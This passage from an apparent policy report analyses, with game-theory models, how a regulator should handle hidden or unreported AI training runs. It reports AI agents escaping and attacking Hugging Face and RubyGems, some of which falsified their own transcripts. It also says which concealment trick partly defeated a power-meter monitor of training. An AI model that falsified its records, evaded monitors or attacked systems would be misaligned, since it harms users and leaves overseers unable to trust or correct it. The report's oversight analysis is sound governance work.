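That restraint depends on the size of the feared loss. If the regulator's loss from a successful hidden run were 2,000 instead of 100, a belief of 1 per cent would justify a stop order. The regulator would then be willing to stop developers without any evidence against them. Someone who argues that a single training run could cause an enormous catastrophe is therefore also arguing, perhaps without meaning to, for acting on very weak suspicion. That may be right if the danger is real, but the regulator should expect nearly all the developers it stops to be innocent.

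### What the law changes

The commitment problem arises between states because nobody can enforce their promises. A developer and its regulator, by contrast, are both subject to courts. If a developer agrees to train in stages, admit inspectors before each stage and keep every copy of the model in a named data centre, a court can later hold it to those terms. An unreported run therefore creates a commitment problem only if the finished model lets its developer escape the courts' authority, or makes the government unwilling to enforce the agreement in court.

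For most models, an unreported training run seems unlikely to shift power from the regulator to the company. If a company sells access to its model as an online service, the Commission can order the model off the European market during or after training, so the regulator loses little by waiting. If the company has published the model's parameters, people may have copied them, and no order can recall the copies. Publication can do lasting harm, but it doesn't strengthen the company against the regulator. The regulator therefore has a reason to act before publication, which may come months after training ends.

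An unreported training run would shift power only if the resulting model made its developer harder to punish or monitor. A defence ministry that relied on the model might argue against any sanction, or a foreign government might protect the company for the sake of the model. In the extreme case, the model could help its developer break into the regulator's computers or hide later runs. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 make this extreme case less remote, though nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted them to happen.

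A regulator also cannot infer the size of the shift from the size of the run, because training compute is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be. Pistillo and colleagues stress this imprecision and recommend that legislators treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. An unreported run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is a good reason to ask what the model can do, but not, by itself, to treat the developer as a rising power.

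A company also cannot fight back as a state can, so a stop order does the enforcer much less harm than a war would. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, preventive measures that do the enforcer little harm more often hit the innocent. Courts have the opposite effect, because a regulator that must produce evidence cannot stop 78 per cent of developers with clean records, and one that expects to lose in court has another reason to hold back.

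If courts reject every order that lacks evidence, a determined developer need only worry about discrepancies, and it benefits from hiding a run whenever the detection rate is below about 71 per cent, the same threshold as before. The legal safeguards that protect honest developers therefore make a fait accompli more attractive to dishonest ones, unless the regulator gets better at finding hidden runs.

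A regulator has better means of investigating a developer than a state has of investigating a foreign rival. It can demand records, question staff and punish false answers, while a state often has to rely on spies to learn about a rival's weapons. A regulator can also correct a mistake by lifting a stop order after two weeks and compensating the developer, whereas nobody can undo an invasion. A short halt that ends once inspectors have seen the cluster would harm both sides less than a permanent one, so the regulator would need less evidence to justify it.

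In Europe, however, the regulator may be unable to order a halt to training, the measure that matters most here, since the Commission does not list it among its powers. If it cannot, its strongest measures apply only when the model reaches the market. A developer that wanted to present a finished model as a fait accompli would have most of the training period to do so.

### Sabotage between states

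The theory of preventive war applies to AI more directly between governments, because no court can enforce their promises to each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear states refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues world dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

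Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why rivals would feel threatened by a state developing a very capable AI system. The state might lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or it might keep control and use the system to threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals could respond with covert operations to degrade a training run, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, and believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

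In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this is an attempt to deter a chosen shift of power by threatening to prevent it. It should keep the peace if rivals can see each other's projects well. Hendrycks and colleagues appear to recognise this, since their recommendations for keeping MAIM stable include transparency into data centres and clearly communicated steps of escalation. They also want states to build AI infrastructure far from cities, which would limit deaths from a strike.

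If sabotage is as easy as claimed, the threat is more credible. But a government that can disable a data centre cheaply and secretly will do so on weaker evidence, and will more often hit a project that threatened nobody. A strike that kills few civilians is also easier for a government to order.

The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is mixed. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. Governments can evidently fear a shift of power greatly and still let it happen, presumably because they think an attack would be even worse.

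Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still only a theoretical possibility, and leaders who have no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to sabotage a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking China or the United States. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

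They do not rule out a preventive attack. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. But they also report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If that is right, the shift of power would be small and an attack would not be worthwhile.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that attempts to measure what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. This matters to regulators as much as to governments. Two governments can look at the same data centre and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome requires a signal that the threatened side can trust, and capability tests do not yet provide one. Compute is easier to measure, so it is important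 to know how many large training runs a regulator could detect.

### Where monitoring can miss a run

Detection looks promising on a cluster that the regulator already watches. During large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even as its pace drifts. The method needs only a meter on the building's electricity supply that takes at least two readings a second, and the regulator does not have to trust the operator.

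In tests on simulated data, the operator claimed that the cluster was only running finished models for customers. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways of hiding it that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method on short recordings, concealing the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

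In the example, a hidden run would be unprofitable if the detection rate were above about 71 per cent, so a rate of 87 per cent would be enough. Hiding a run also takes more compute. In small-scale training, the successful trick required between 93 and 267 per cent more to reach the same quality. A run that would normally take 29 days would then last between 8 and 15 weeks on the same chips, giving the regulator more time to find it. It is unclear whether the increase would be as large for the biggest models, and a simulation may leave out irregularities that occur in real buildings.

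Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up when the regulator checks every day. If each day's check of an honest cluster has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31 per cent. If 5 per cent of developers are determined and all of them set off an alarm during the year, a single alarm would raise the regulator's belief that a developer is determined to only about 15 per cent, too low to justify a stop order. But a hidden run lasting eight weeks would set off alarms on about 49 of its 56 days, while an honest cluster would average one every 1,000 days. Before issuing a stop order, a regulator should therefore wait for several alarms and check whether an unusual but lawful workload is causing them.

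Counting operations on watched clusters leaves other gaps. The study for the Joint Research Centre treats checking declared compute as a separate problem from confirming that developers have declared every run. A developer can report one run accurately and omit another. An accurate total also does not show what a run is for.

Developers may also split a large job into pieces that each look too small to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* calls this practice compute structuring and examines how cloud providers, which rent out chips, could detect it. The paper finds detection likely feasible under realistic assumptions about what providers can observe, but describes future changes in AI workloads that could defeat the method. Detection by cloud providers would not cover developers that train on their own chips.

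*Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, considers how the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, may limit what cloud providers can do for the US government. Courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring its customers' data. They may also give less protection to figures on how much compute a customer used than to the encrypted content of its work. A regulator could then learn the size of a job more easily than its purpose, so it would have to rely on usage figures, the kind of evidence that honest mistakes most often distort.

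The largest gap is undeclared clusters. The power method works only where the regulator has installed a meter, and a cloud provider can report only on its own machines. Since a determined developer chooses where to train, its chance of avoiding detection depends on the least watched site it can use. Suppose the regulator would catch 87 per cent of hidden runs on metered clusters but only 30 per cent on undeclared ones. A hidden run on an undeclared cluster would be worth 120 − 170 × 0.3 = 69 to the developer, and better meters elsewhere would not change that figure.

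## What a developer's response reveals and when to wait for it

A developer caught in a breach can explain itself, correct its report, open its records, accept an inspection, delay, sue or leave the country. Its choice may reveal more about its intentions than the breach did. But a determined developer will imitate a limited one whenever it gives up little by doing so. The theories below come from research on job markets, consumer goods, law enforcement and relations between states. The numbers and the application to compute reporting are original.

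### What makes a response informative

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can reveal information that a claim can't. Employers in his model can't see which applicants are productive, and every applicant would claim to be. Education can distinguish the productive applicants even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that they find it easier than the others do. Employers then pay graduates more, and productive people study long enough to earn the higher wage, while the others decide it isn't worth the effort.

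In the running example, avoiding the sanction improves a limited developer's result by 52 and a determined developer's by 170. A response that reduces both types' results by the same amount doesn't reveal which type the developer is, because a determined developer will accept any reduction that a limited one would accept to avoid the sanction.

### Explanations, corrections and deposits

Either type can easily claim that an engineer read the wrong line of a data sheet, so the regulator learns something only if it can check the claim. A developer that made this mistake should have a spreadsheet with the wrong chip speed in it, dated before the regulator's first question. A determined developer would have to forge one or have planned the excuse in advance.

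A developer also loses little by filing the correct figure once the regulator knows it. A correction is more informative if it goes beyond what the regulator had found, for example if a developer asked about one run reports two others that it had also miscounted. Even then, a determined developer might admit to miscounting two harmless runs to keep a dangerous one hidden.

A developer could also offer to give something up as proof of good faith. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between governments: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper distinguishes four kinds of costly signal.

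| Kind of signal | When the sender bears the cost | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Sign a contract with a large penalty for hiding another run |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Make a payment that it can't get back |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Pay every year for an inspectors' office |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of it by keeping its promise | Leave a refundable deposit |

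Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does and will therefore accept them too. Likewise, in the example, a non-refundable payment would have to exceed 170 before a determined developer refused to make it, but a limited developer would pay no more than 52.

A refundable deposit avoids this problem. Suppose the regulator drops the case in return for a deposit of D and has an even chance of discovering a dangerous project later. If it does, it keeps the deposit and imposes the sanction as well. A determined developer that leaves the deposit expects

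½ × 120 + ½ × (−50 − D) = 35 − D/2.

If D is more than 170, this is worse than accepting the sanction at once. A limited developer expects to get its deposit back. Even if it had a 2 per cent chance of losing the deposit and being sanctioned by mistake, a deposit of 170 would lower its payoff by only about 4 on average.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but note that they are unfamiliar and that a developer may gain more from breaking a promise than it would lose from any realistic deposit. If the project were worth 1,200 to the developer instead of 120, the deposit would have to exceed 1,250. A startup might not have that much, even if it intended to keep its promise.

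### Opening the records

In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why people treat silence as bad news. Both considered sellers who can prove how good their product is but can't be forced to. Suppose instead that five developers each have one unreported run, and that the runs used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that knows only this range will assume that a silent developer's run is average, at 3 × 10^25. The two developers with smaller runs therefore open their records. The average among those still silent rises to 4 × 10^25, so the third developer opens its records too, and then the fourth. The regulator can now infer that the one developer still silent has the largest run.

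This reasoning holds only if developers have reliable records, opening them is free, and the regulator knows both. Records can be wrong even when a developer hands them over in good faith. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified their own transcripts.

Honest developers also have reasons to withhold their records. Training logs show how a company mixes its data and how efficiently it uses its chips, which competitors would like to know. Contracts may oblige it to protect customers' information. Its lawyers may think the request exceeds the regulator's powers and fear that other governments would expect the same access. Some companies may have kept poor records.

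Suppose that, after an ambiguous breach, the regulator believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer is determined. Determined developers refuse to open their records 60 per cent of the time, and limited ones 20 per cent. A refusal then raises the belief to 25 per cent, enough to justify the sanction. If limited developers refused 40 per cent of the time, the belief would rise to only 14 per cent, and the regulator should hold back. The regulator can make refusals more informative by removing the innocent reasons for them, for instance by reading the logs on the company's premises and taking no copies.

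*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives a less obvious reason for refusing. In its model, a small power may invest in advanced weapons, and a big power that cannot see them decides whether to attack. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, but the small power can turn them away. An unarmed state refuses inspection because some big powers would attack if they knew it was defenceless. An armed state also refuses if it fears that revealing its weapons would suggest it might share them with terrorists. Refusal therefore doesn't prove that a state is armed, and in one equilibrium nobody ever accepts inspection.

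Such ambiguity can even be useful. When everyone discloses, the small power always tries to arm, because it would be attacked if inspectors found it unarmed. When nobody discloses, doubt about whether it is armed protects it, and it sometimes doesn't try to arm if weapons are expensive enough. Baliga and Sjöström show that every type of big power can then be better off without inspections.

That second result probably does not apply to compute reporting, since a regulator does not want to attack a developer that turns out to be harmless. But the reason an armed state stays silent does apply, because inspectors can verify how much a developer computed but not what it intends. A limited developer whose records would reveal an unexpectedly powerful model may withhold them for fear that the regulator will infer the worst.

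### Accepting an inspection

Once refusing an inspection is sure to bring the sanction, both types of developer will let inspectors in. Even a determined developer will agree, because an inspection might miss the project, while refusal guarantees punishment. Agreeing therefore does not reveal which type a developer is, and the regulator has to rely on what the inspectors find.

If 5 per cent of developers are determined and the accident rate is 1 per cent, the regulator initially puts the probability that a developer in breach is determined at 84 per cent. A clean inspection lowers this below 19 per cent only if inspectors find more than 95 per cent of dangerous projects. If the accident rate is 10 per cent, the initial probability is 34 per cent, and inspectors need to find only about 55 per cent of dangerous projects. A quick inspection may therefore clear a developer that made a common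 mistake, but not one whose breach is hard to explain as an accident.

A suspicious finding is also hard to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, on arms control, points out that a reliable system gives the inspecting side reason to trust the evidence more, but also reason to doubt that the other side would have risked a violation. States have responded to inspectors in different ways. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, while South Korea cooperated after disclosing undeclared experiments in 2004.

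### Delay, lawsuits and departure

A determined developer benefits from delay when it needs a few more weeks to finish a model. A limited developer may also ask for time, because its lawyers are busy or its engineers have to reconstruct an old calculation. The regulator can tell the two apart by offering an extension on condition that the developer pauses the run in question. A developer that only needs time to find its documents loses much less from the pause than one racing to finish a model.

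How much a company's response to a pause reveals depends on its schedule. *A Question of Costliness* models a state that is unsure how far ahead another state is looking, and finds that this uncertainty makes it harder to judge how costly, and so how credible, a signal is. A two-week pause would barely affect a company with no launch planned, but could ruin an honest startup that has promised its investors a product by the end of the month.

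A lawsuit is expensive for both types, and the determined type has more to gain from winning. The regulator learns more from the developer's conduct during the case than from the lawsuit itself. A company can challenge a fine in court and still let inspectors see the cluster, but a developer trying to delay enforcement would want to keep them out.

Companies sometimes sue on principle. In 2026 the US Department of Defense named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation but, according to LawAI, which takes the company's side, accepted that the department could stop using its products and offered to help it switch suppliers. The appeals court upheld the designation but saw no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

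Leaving a market is harder for a limited developer to justify. A company that sells to European customers loses their business if it leaves, while one that wants a model for its own use loses very little. Honest companies also leave markets because the rules are burdensome, but they usually plan this for months. A developer that copies a model to another country within days of the regulator's first question is much more suspicious, and the regulator may have little time to act.

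### Reporting before anyone asks

A developer can also report its own violation before the regulator has found anything. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study how to encourage this without weakening deterrence. As in Becker's model, an offender who stays silent expects to lose the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. The authority can guarantee anyone who confesses a sanction of that amount, or slightly less. Offenders then confess, but breaking the rule is no more attractive than before.

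The Commission could apply this to the European fine. If hiding a run brings an expected fine of €300 million, the Commission could reduce the fine for late filers from €600 million to just below €300 million. A developer that has missed the deadline would then no longer have the reason described earlier to hide its run.

The regulator also saves work, because it need not examine developers who report themselves. If 100 of 1,000 developers have broken the rule and the regulator examines half of all developers, it has to carry out 500 examinations. If the 100 offenders report themselves, it can examine half of the other 900 and needs only 450.

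Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should shrink as the evidence against an offender grows. A developer that confesses when the chance of detection is 50 per cent should pay half the fine. If an unexplained electricity bill has already raised that chance to 90 per cent, the discount should be only 10 per cent, which leaves a fine of €540 million.

In their model, offenders keep whatever they gained from the offence, but a determined developer loses its gain if it reports its project. In the running example, a limited developer that has broken the rule by accident expects −24 if it says nothing, so it will report itself for any penalty below 24. A determined developer expects 35 if it stays silent and will never report the project truthfully. A prompt and complete report is therefore good evidence that a developer is limited.

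Such reports also make the remaining breaches more suspicious. If half of the developers that accidentally break the rule notice and report it, the regulator's belief that an unreported breach was deliberate rises from 84 to 91 per cent. It does not reach 100 per cent, because some companies never discover their mistake. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason people fail to report, along with discounts that are too small and offenders knowing that they are unlikely to be caught. Environmental enforcement offers some data on how firms respond to such discounts.

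### Why cooperation may not last

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd, 2005) applies costly signals to states that distrust each other. A state that wants peace can make a concession large enough that an aggressive state would refuse to make the same one, but small enough that the peaceful state will survive if its rival takes advantage. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return.

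It is less clear how often such concessions are available. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) note that there was little empirical work on reassurance between states. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that it is systematically harder for a state to prove that it is friendly than that it is willing to fight.

The first problem is that a state that is growing stronger will cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. A developer halfway through a training run has the same incentive to cooperate until the model is finished. The second is that many friendly gestures harm even a sincere state, just as opening its records may expose a limited developer's trade secrets. If sincere states send only weak signals, hostile ones can easily copy them. The third is that observers may not know which issue a gesture concerns. A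 developer might cooperate fully on child safety or copyright, where it has nothing to hide, and the regulator could mistake this for openness about its training runs.

Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A developer may sincerely promise to stay below a threshold but have new owners or ambitions by the time its model turns out to be very powerful. A good response to one breach is therefore weaker evidence about a project that will take three years than about one that will end next month.

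Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, proposes a partial solution. If a declining state fully trusts every rising state that cooperates, hostile rising states have a strong reason to pretend to be friendly. Limited containment, short of war, reduces what they gain by pretending. They are then more likely to show their intentions early, and continued cooperation becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. In the model, these signals are informative enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, likewise argue that limited conflict can make assurances credible and prevent a larger conflict.

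A regulator could apply limited containment by capping a developer's compute until inspectors finish, even if the developer is being helpful. Suppose a determined developer would gain 120 by cooperating until its model is finished, or 60 by taking a half-trained model abroad today. Without the cap, it will cooperate. If the cap reduces the value of the finished project to 50, it will leave, revealing that it is determined, while a limited developer loses perhaps 3 and stays.

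This helps only if the regulator can still act against a developer that leaves. In *Hedging for Better Bets* the declining state can still resort to preventive war, but the company, its staff and its model may already be out of a regulator's reach. The Commission may also lack the power to impose such a restriction during training.

An earlier study, Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline*, describes the opposite method, in which a declining state withdraws from one region and watches what the rising state does there. The study's historical cases largely support the theory, but suggest that leaders seldom understood how much they could learn this way. A regulator could similarly reduce its checks on one low-risk cluster, while quietly monitoring the cluster's electricity use, and see whether the developer takes advantage.

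### Why a strong authority might wait

A regulator that waits to see what a developer does next may look timid in the meantime. Levine and Ohanian, whose model of small and large attacks came up earlier, explain why a strong authority might still wait.

The game has two periods. An incumbent announces how severely it will punish a small attack in the first period and a larger one in the second. It then learns privately whether punishing would reduce its payoff by a little or a lot. It may secretly abandon its announcement, but doing so reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. Some challengers are committed to the first attack and can't be deterred from it. They try to withdraw afterwards, and most may succeed. Normal challengers attack only if they expect to gain from it.

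A normal challenger that plans both attacks cares only about the total punishment, so the incumbent can delay punishment without deterring it any less. Delay also leaves the incumbent with fewer challengers to punish. Suppose ten committed challengers make a small attack and six of them then withdraw. The incumbent has to punish all ten if it punishes at once, but only four if it saves the whole punishment for the second period. Because it expects to carry out the delayed threat less often, it is also less tempted to abandon it.

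If an incumbent would lose enough by abandoning its threat, normal challengers believe the threat and never attack. Both strong and weak incumbents then let small attacks pass, so leniency does not reveal that an incumbent is weak. Levine and Ohanian call this appeasement a sign of strength, because an incumbent that everyone already believes does not need to fight small attacks to make its threat credible.

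If weak incumbents would abandon the threat, normal challengers attack to find out which kind they face. A strong incumbent then punishes immediately, just severely enough that a weak one would not copy it. This is Spence's signaling logic applied to the punisher. The punishment prevents a second attack but not the first. In that equilibrium, failing to respond does reveal weakness.

Levine and Ohanian use Turkey to illustrate the benefits of waiting. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, met almost no response, and has not attacked Greece or the rest of the island since. They also defend Neville Chamberlain, who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 but went to war over Poland a year later. On their reading, Chamberlain chose a reasonable strategy but had the bad luck to face an opponent who would not stop.

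The defence of Chamberlain shows a limitation of the model, in which the first attack doesn't make the second any harder to punish. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, it acquired the country's tanks and arms factories, and it used many of those tanks against France in 1940. It is also easy to decide a state's type once everyone knows what it did.

| | Assumption that favours waiting | Assumption that favours punishing at once |
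|---|---|---|
| Offenders after a small breach | Most stop by themselves | Most go on to something worse |
| A later sanction | Works as well as an early one | Comes after the project is finished or out of reach |
| Abandoning the threat | Costs the regulator a lot | Is easy, so developers doubt the threat |
| Other developers | Do not base their plans on this case | Are watching to see what they can get away with |

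The last row reflects the difference from Treisman's work, in which a state may punish one challenger to discourage another.

Levine and Ohanian also assume that a normal challenger gains too little from a small attack to make one while planning to withdraw. In compute reporting, this assumption fails for a careless developer, which skips a report to save paperwork and never intends to do anything worse. A threat to punish a later, dangerous project will not deter that developer, so a regulator that waits before imposing a severe sanction should still impose a small fine for the missing report.

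### Calculating whether to wait

We can work out the choice in the running example if we ignore the small harm from the breach itself. Let b be the probability the regulator assigns to the developer being determined. If the regulator imposes the severe sanction now, it loses 20 and prevents the later loss of 100. If it waits, it learns the developer's type, then leaves a limited developer alone and sanctions a determined one. The late sanction, however, prevents only a share e of the loss.

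Waiting therefore costs the regulator nothing if the developer is limited, and 20 + (1 − e) × 100 if it is determined. Acting now is better when

20 × (1 − b) < b × (1 − e) × 100.

The left side is the expected loss from punishing a developer that the regulator would have cleared if it had waited. The right side is the harm that a late sanction would fail to prevent.

| Share of the loss that a later sanction prevents (e) | Belief above which the regulator should act now |
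|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 100% | Never |

The formula holds only if the later sanction is still worth imposing, which requires e to be at least 20 per cent. If e is lower, the regulator would do nothing later, so it should act now at any belief above 20 per cent.

At a belief of 50 per cent, the regulator should thus wait if the developer sells its model as an online service and the Commission can withdraw it from the market later, since e might then be 90 per cent. The regulator should act now if the developer is training a model for its own use on a hidden cluster, where e might be 40 per cent or less. When accidents are rare, the belief after a breach is 84 per cent, and waiting makes sense only if a later sanction would prevent at least 96 per cent of the loss.

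These figures overstate the benefit of waiting because they assume that the regulator always learns the developer's type. If the regulator identified only 60 per cent of determined developers in time and suffered the full loss from the rest, the belief needed at e = 90 per cent would fall from 67 to 34 per cent. Before deciding to wait, a regulator should ask what new evidence it expects to receive and when.

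The regulator may also be able to preserve its ability to act later. Suppose the belief is 50 per cent and e is 40 per cent. Acting now means a loss of 20, and waiting means an average loss of 40. But if the developer agrees to keep every copy of the model in one sealed data centre during the investigation, e might rise to 90 per cent. Even if supervising this added 2 to the regulator's loss, the average loss from waiting would be 17, which is lower than for either of the other choices. A determined developer would also find it hard to make the same offer, since it would give up the chance to move the model away.

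### How OpenAI responded in 2026

No developer is publicly known to have faced a case over a missing compute report, so the closest examples concern duties to report incidents or follow safety procedures. These examples show that a company's response is hard to interpret.

OpenAI told the EU AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed it publicly. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so these disclosures are weaker evidence of voluntary self-reporting than they appear. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage in August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a report deserves less credit when the authority would probably have found out anyway. With the attack already public, even a company that wanted to hide its agents' behaviour might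 have sent the same notice.

According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal, which became known only after the attack on Hugging Face.

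Silence in these cases is weak evidence of bad intentions, because the law is unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models not yet on the market. LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. California's SB 53 would often not require a report of such an attack either, because most of its incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt or there has been major damage.

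The delay over the Australian portal is equally hard to interpret without the date on which OpenAI discovered the breach. If OpenAI knew in June, the delay suggests it preferred to keep the breach quiet. If it found out weeks later while reviewing its logs, the delay suggests poor monitoring, which Virkkunen suspected at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. Any developer could offer such an explanation after the event, so outsiders should compare it with what the company wrote before the release.

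LawAI suggests encouraging more reports by giving companies that submit them protection from sanctions, as aviation regulators do, or at least by treating those companies as acting in good faith. Protection would suit accidents, which limited developers want to report anyway. Extending it to deliberate breaches would go further than Kaplow and Shavell recommend. A developer could then break a rule on purpose, report itself and keep the gains.

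## Making the threat believable

A regulator's threat works only if developers expect it to punish violations eventually, whether at once or after a delay. In the running example, those expectations determine whether the severe outcome or the lenient one occurs. A regulator can try to change them by building a record of enforcement, binding itself by law, starting with small penalties or improving its monitoring. Most of the theories below come from research on business competition, pollution and relations between states. Their application to compute reporting, including the numbers used, is original to this report.

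### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the rival opens, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

Backward induction, however, implies that the chain never fights. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The nineteenth competitor knows that a price war in its own town couldn't change what happens in the last one, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. A regulator dealing with a series of careless developers has the same problem. If everyone knows that it would rather not punish, punishing one developer doesn't change what the next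 one expects.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the result changes if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is strong, meaning that it gains from fighting. A weak chain then fights early competitors as well, because sharing a market even once would prove that it was weak and lead all the others to enter.

In one of their examples, competitors start out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is strong, and stay away if they think a price war is more likely than not. No competitor enters while at least four remain, so in Selten's 20 towns the first 17 would stay away. When three remain, the next one enters. A weak chain fights back a third of the time, so the overall chance of a price war is 40 per cent, which is too low to keep the competitor out. If the chain fights, the remaining competitors raise their estimate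 of the chance that it is strong to 25 per cent.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result without assuming that the chain gains from price wars. Competitors need only suspect that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, price wars almost disappear, but the threat can still deter.

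A strong regulator would be like the agencies Stigler complained about, which ignore the burden their sanctions place on others. Developers can't be sure the AI Office isn't such an agency, and in the running example even a small chance of punishment deters limited developers.

Reputation is harder to make worthwhile for the regulator than for the chain in Kreps and Wilson's main case, where keeping one competitor out gains the chain more than it loses in a price war. In the running example, punishing a limited developer lowers the regulator's payoff by 19 compared with overlooking the breach, and each later breach it prevents raises that payoff by only 1. The regulator gains overall only if the punishment prevents at least 20 later breaches.

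### A reputation among a handful of companies

Only a few companies train models large enough to report, so 20 breaches may take many years to occur. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. If the regulator gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before, preventing one breach a year forever is worth 9 to it. The regulator would have to prevent three a year to recover the 19. Five developers with one reportable run each a year could provide enough opportunities, but two could not.

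The number of companies matters less than the number of runs. Kreps and Wilson find that one competitor with many chances to enter behaves like many competitors with one chance each, provided the chain knows what the competitor stands to gain. If each side is unsure about the other, the competitor also has a reputation to protect. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which both sides keep accepting losses in the hope that the other will give in first. A large developer might likewise contest every fine and break the rule again to convince the Commission that enforcement is not worth the trouble, and with a large legal budget it could keep this up for years.

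A small industry helps because every company would hear about the first fine. Shimshack and Ward's (2005) field research on water pollution also suggests that a fine can influence firms other than the one fined. But a private warning builds no reputation for enforcement, and because the Commission prefers dialogue, other developers may never learn how it handled an early case.

### Letting some cases go

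Treisman accepts this reasoning but adds that fighting uses up resources. For example, a regulator might face two developers in turn. A developer loses 30 by obeying the rule, and the regulator gains 30. Each side loses 20 in a court case, which a strong regulator can use to force the developer to comply. But the first case exhausts the staff, so a second would recover only 15.

If the regulator sues the first developer, it gains 10. The second developer then knows that another case would cost the regulator 20 to recover 15, so it can safely break the rule. If the regulator overlooks the first breach, it can still afford to sue over the second. If the second developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the regulator is strong, breaking the rule would cost it 0.7 × (30 + 20) = 35 on average, while obeying costs 30, so it obeys. The regulator ends up with 30 instead of 10. As in Levine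 and Ohanian's model, overlooking the first breach does not make a strong regulator look weak.

Treisman contrasts the British Empire, where selective concessions seem to have slowed the decline, with Spain under Philip IV, which hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation. He also argues that when a state gives way in a conflict where fighting would be very damaging, others learn little about what it will do where fighting would be less damaging. A regulator could overlook a slightly late form without weakening its threat against hidden clusters, as long as developers understood why it treated the two differently.

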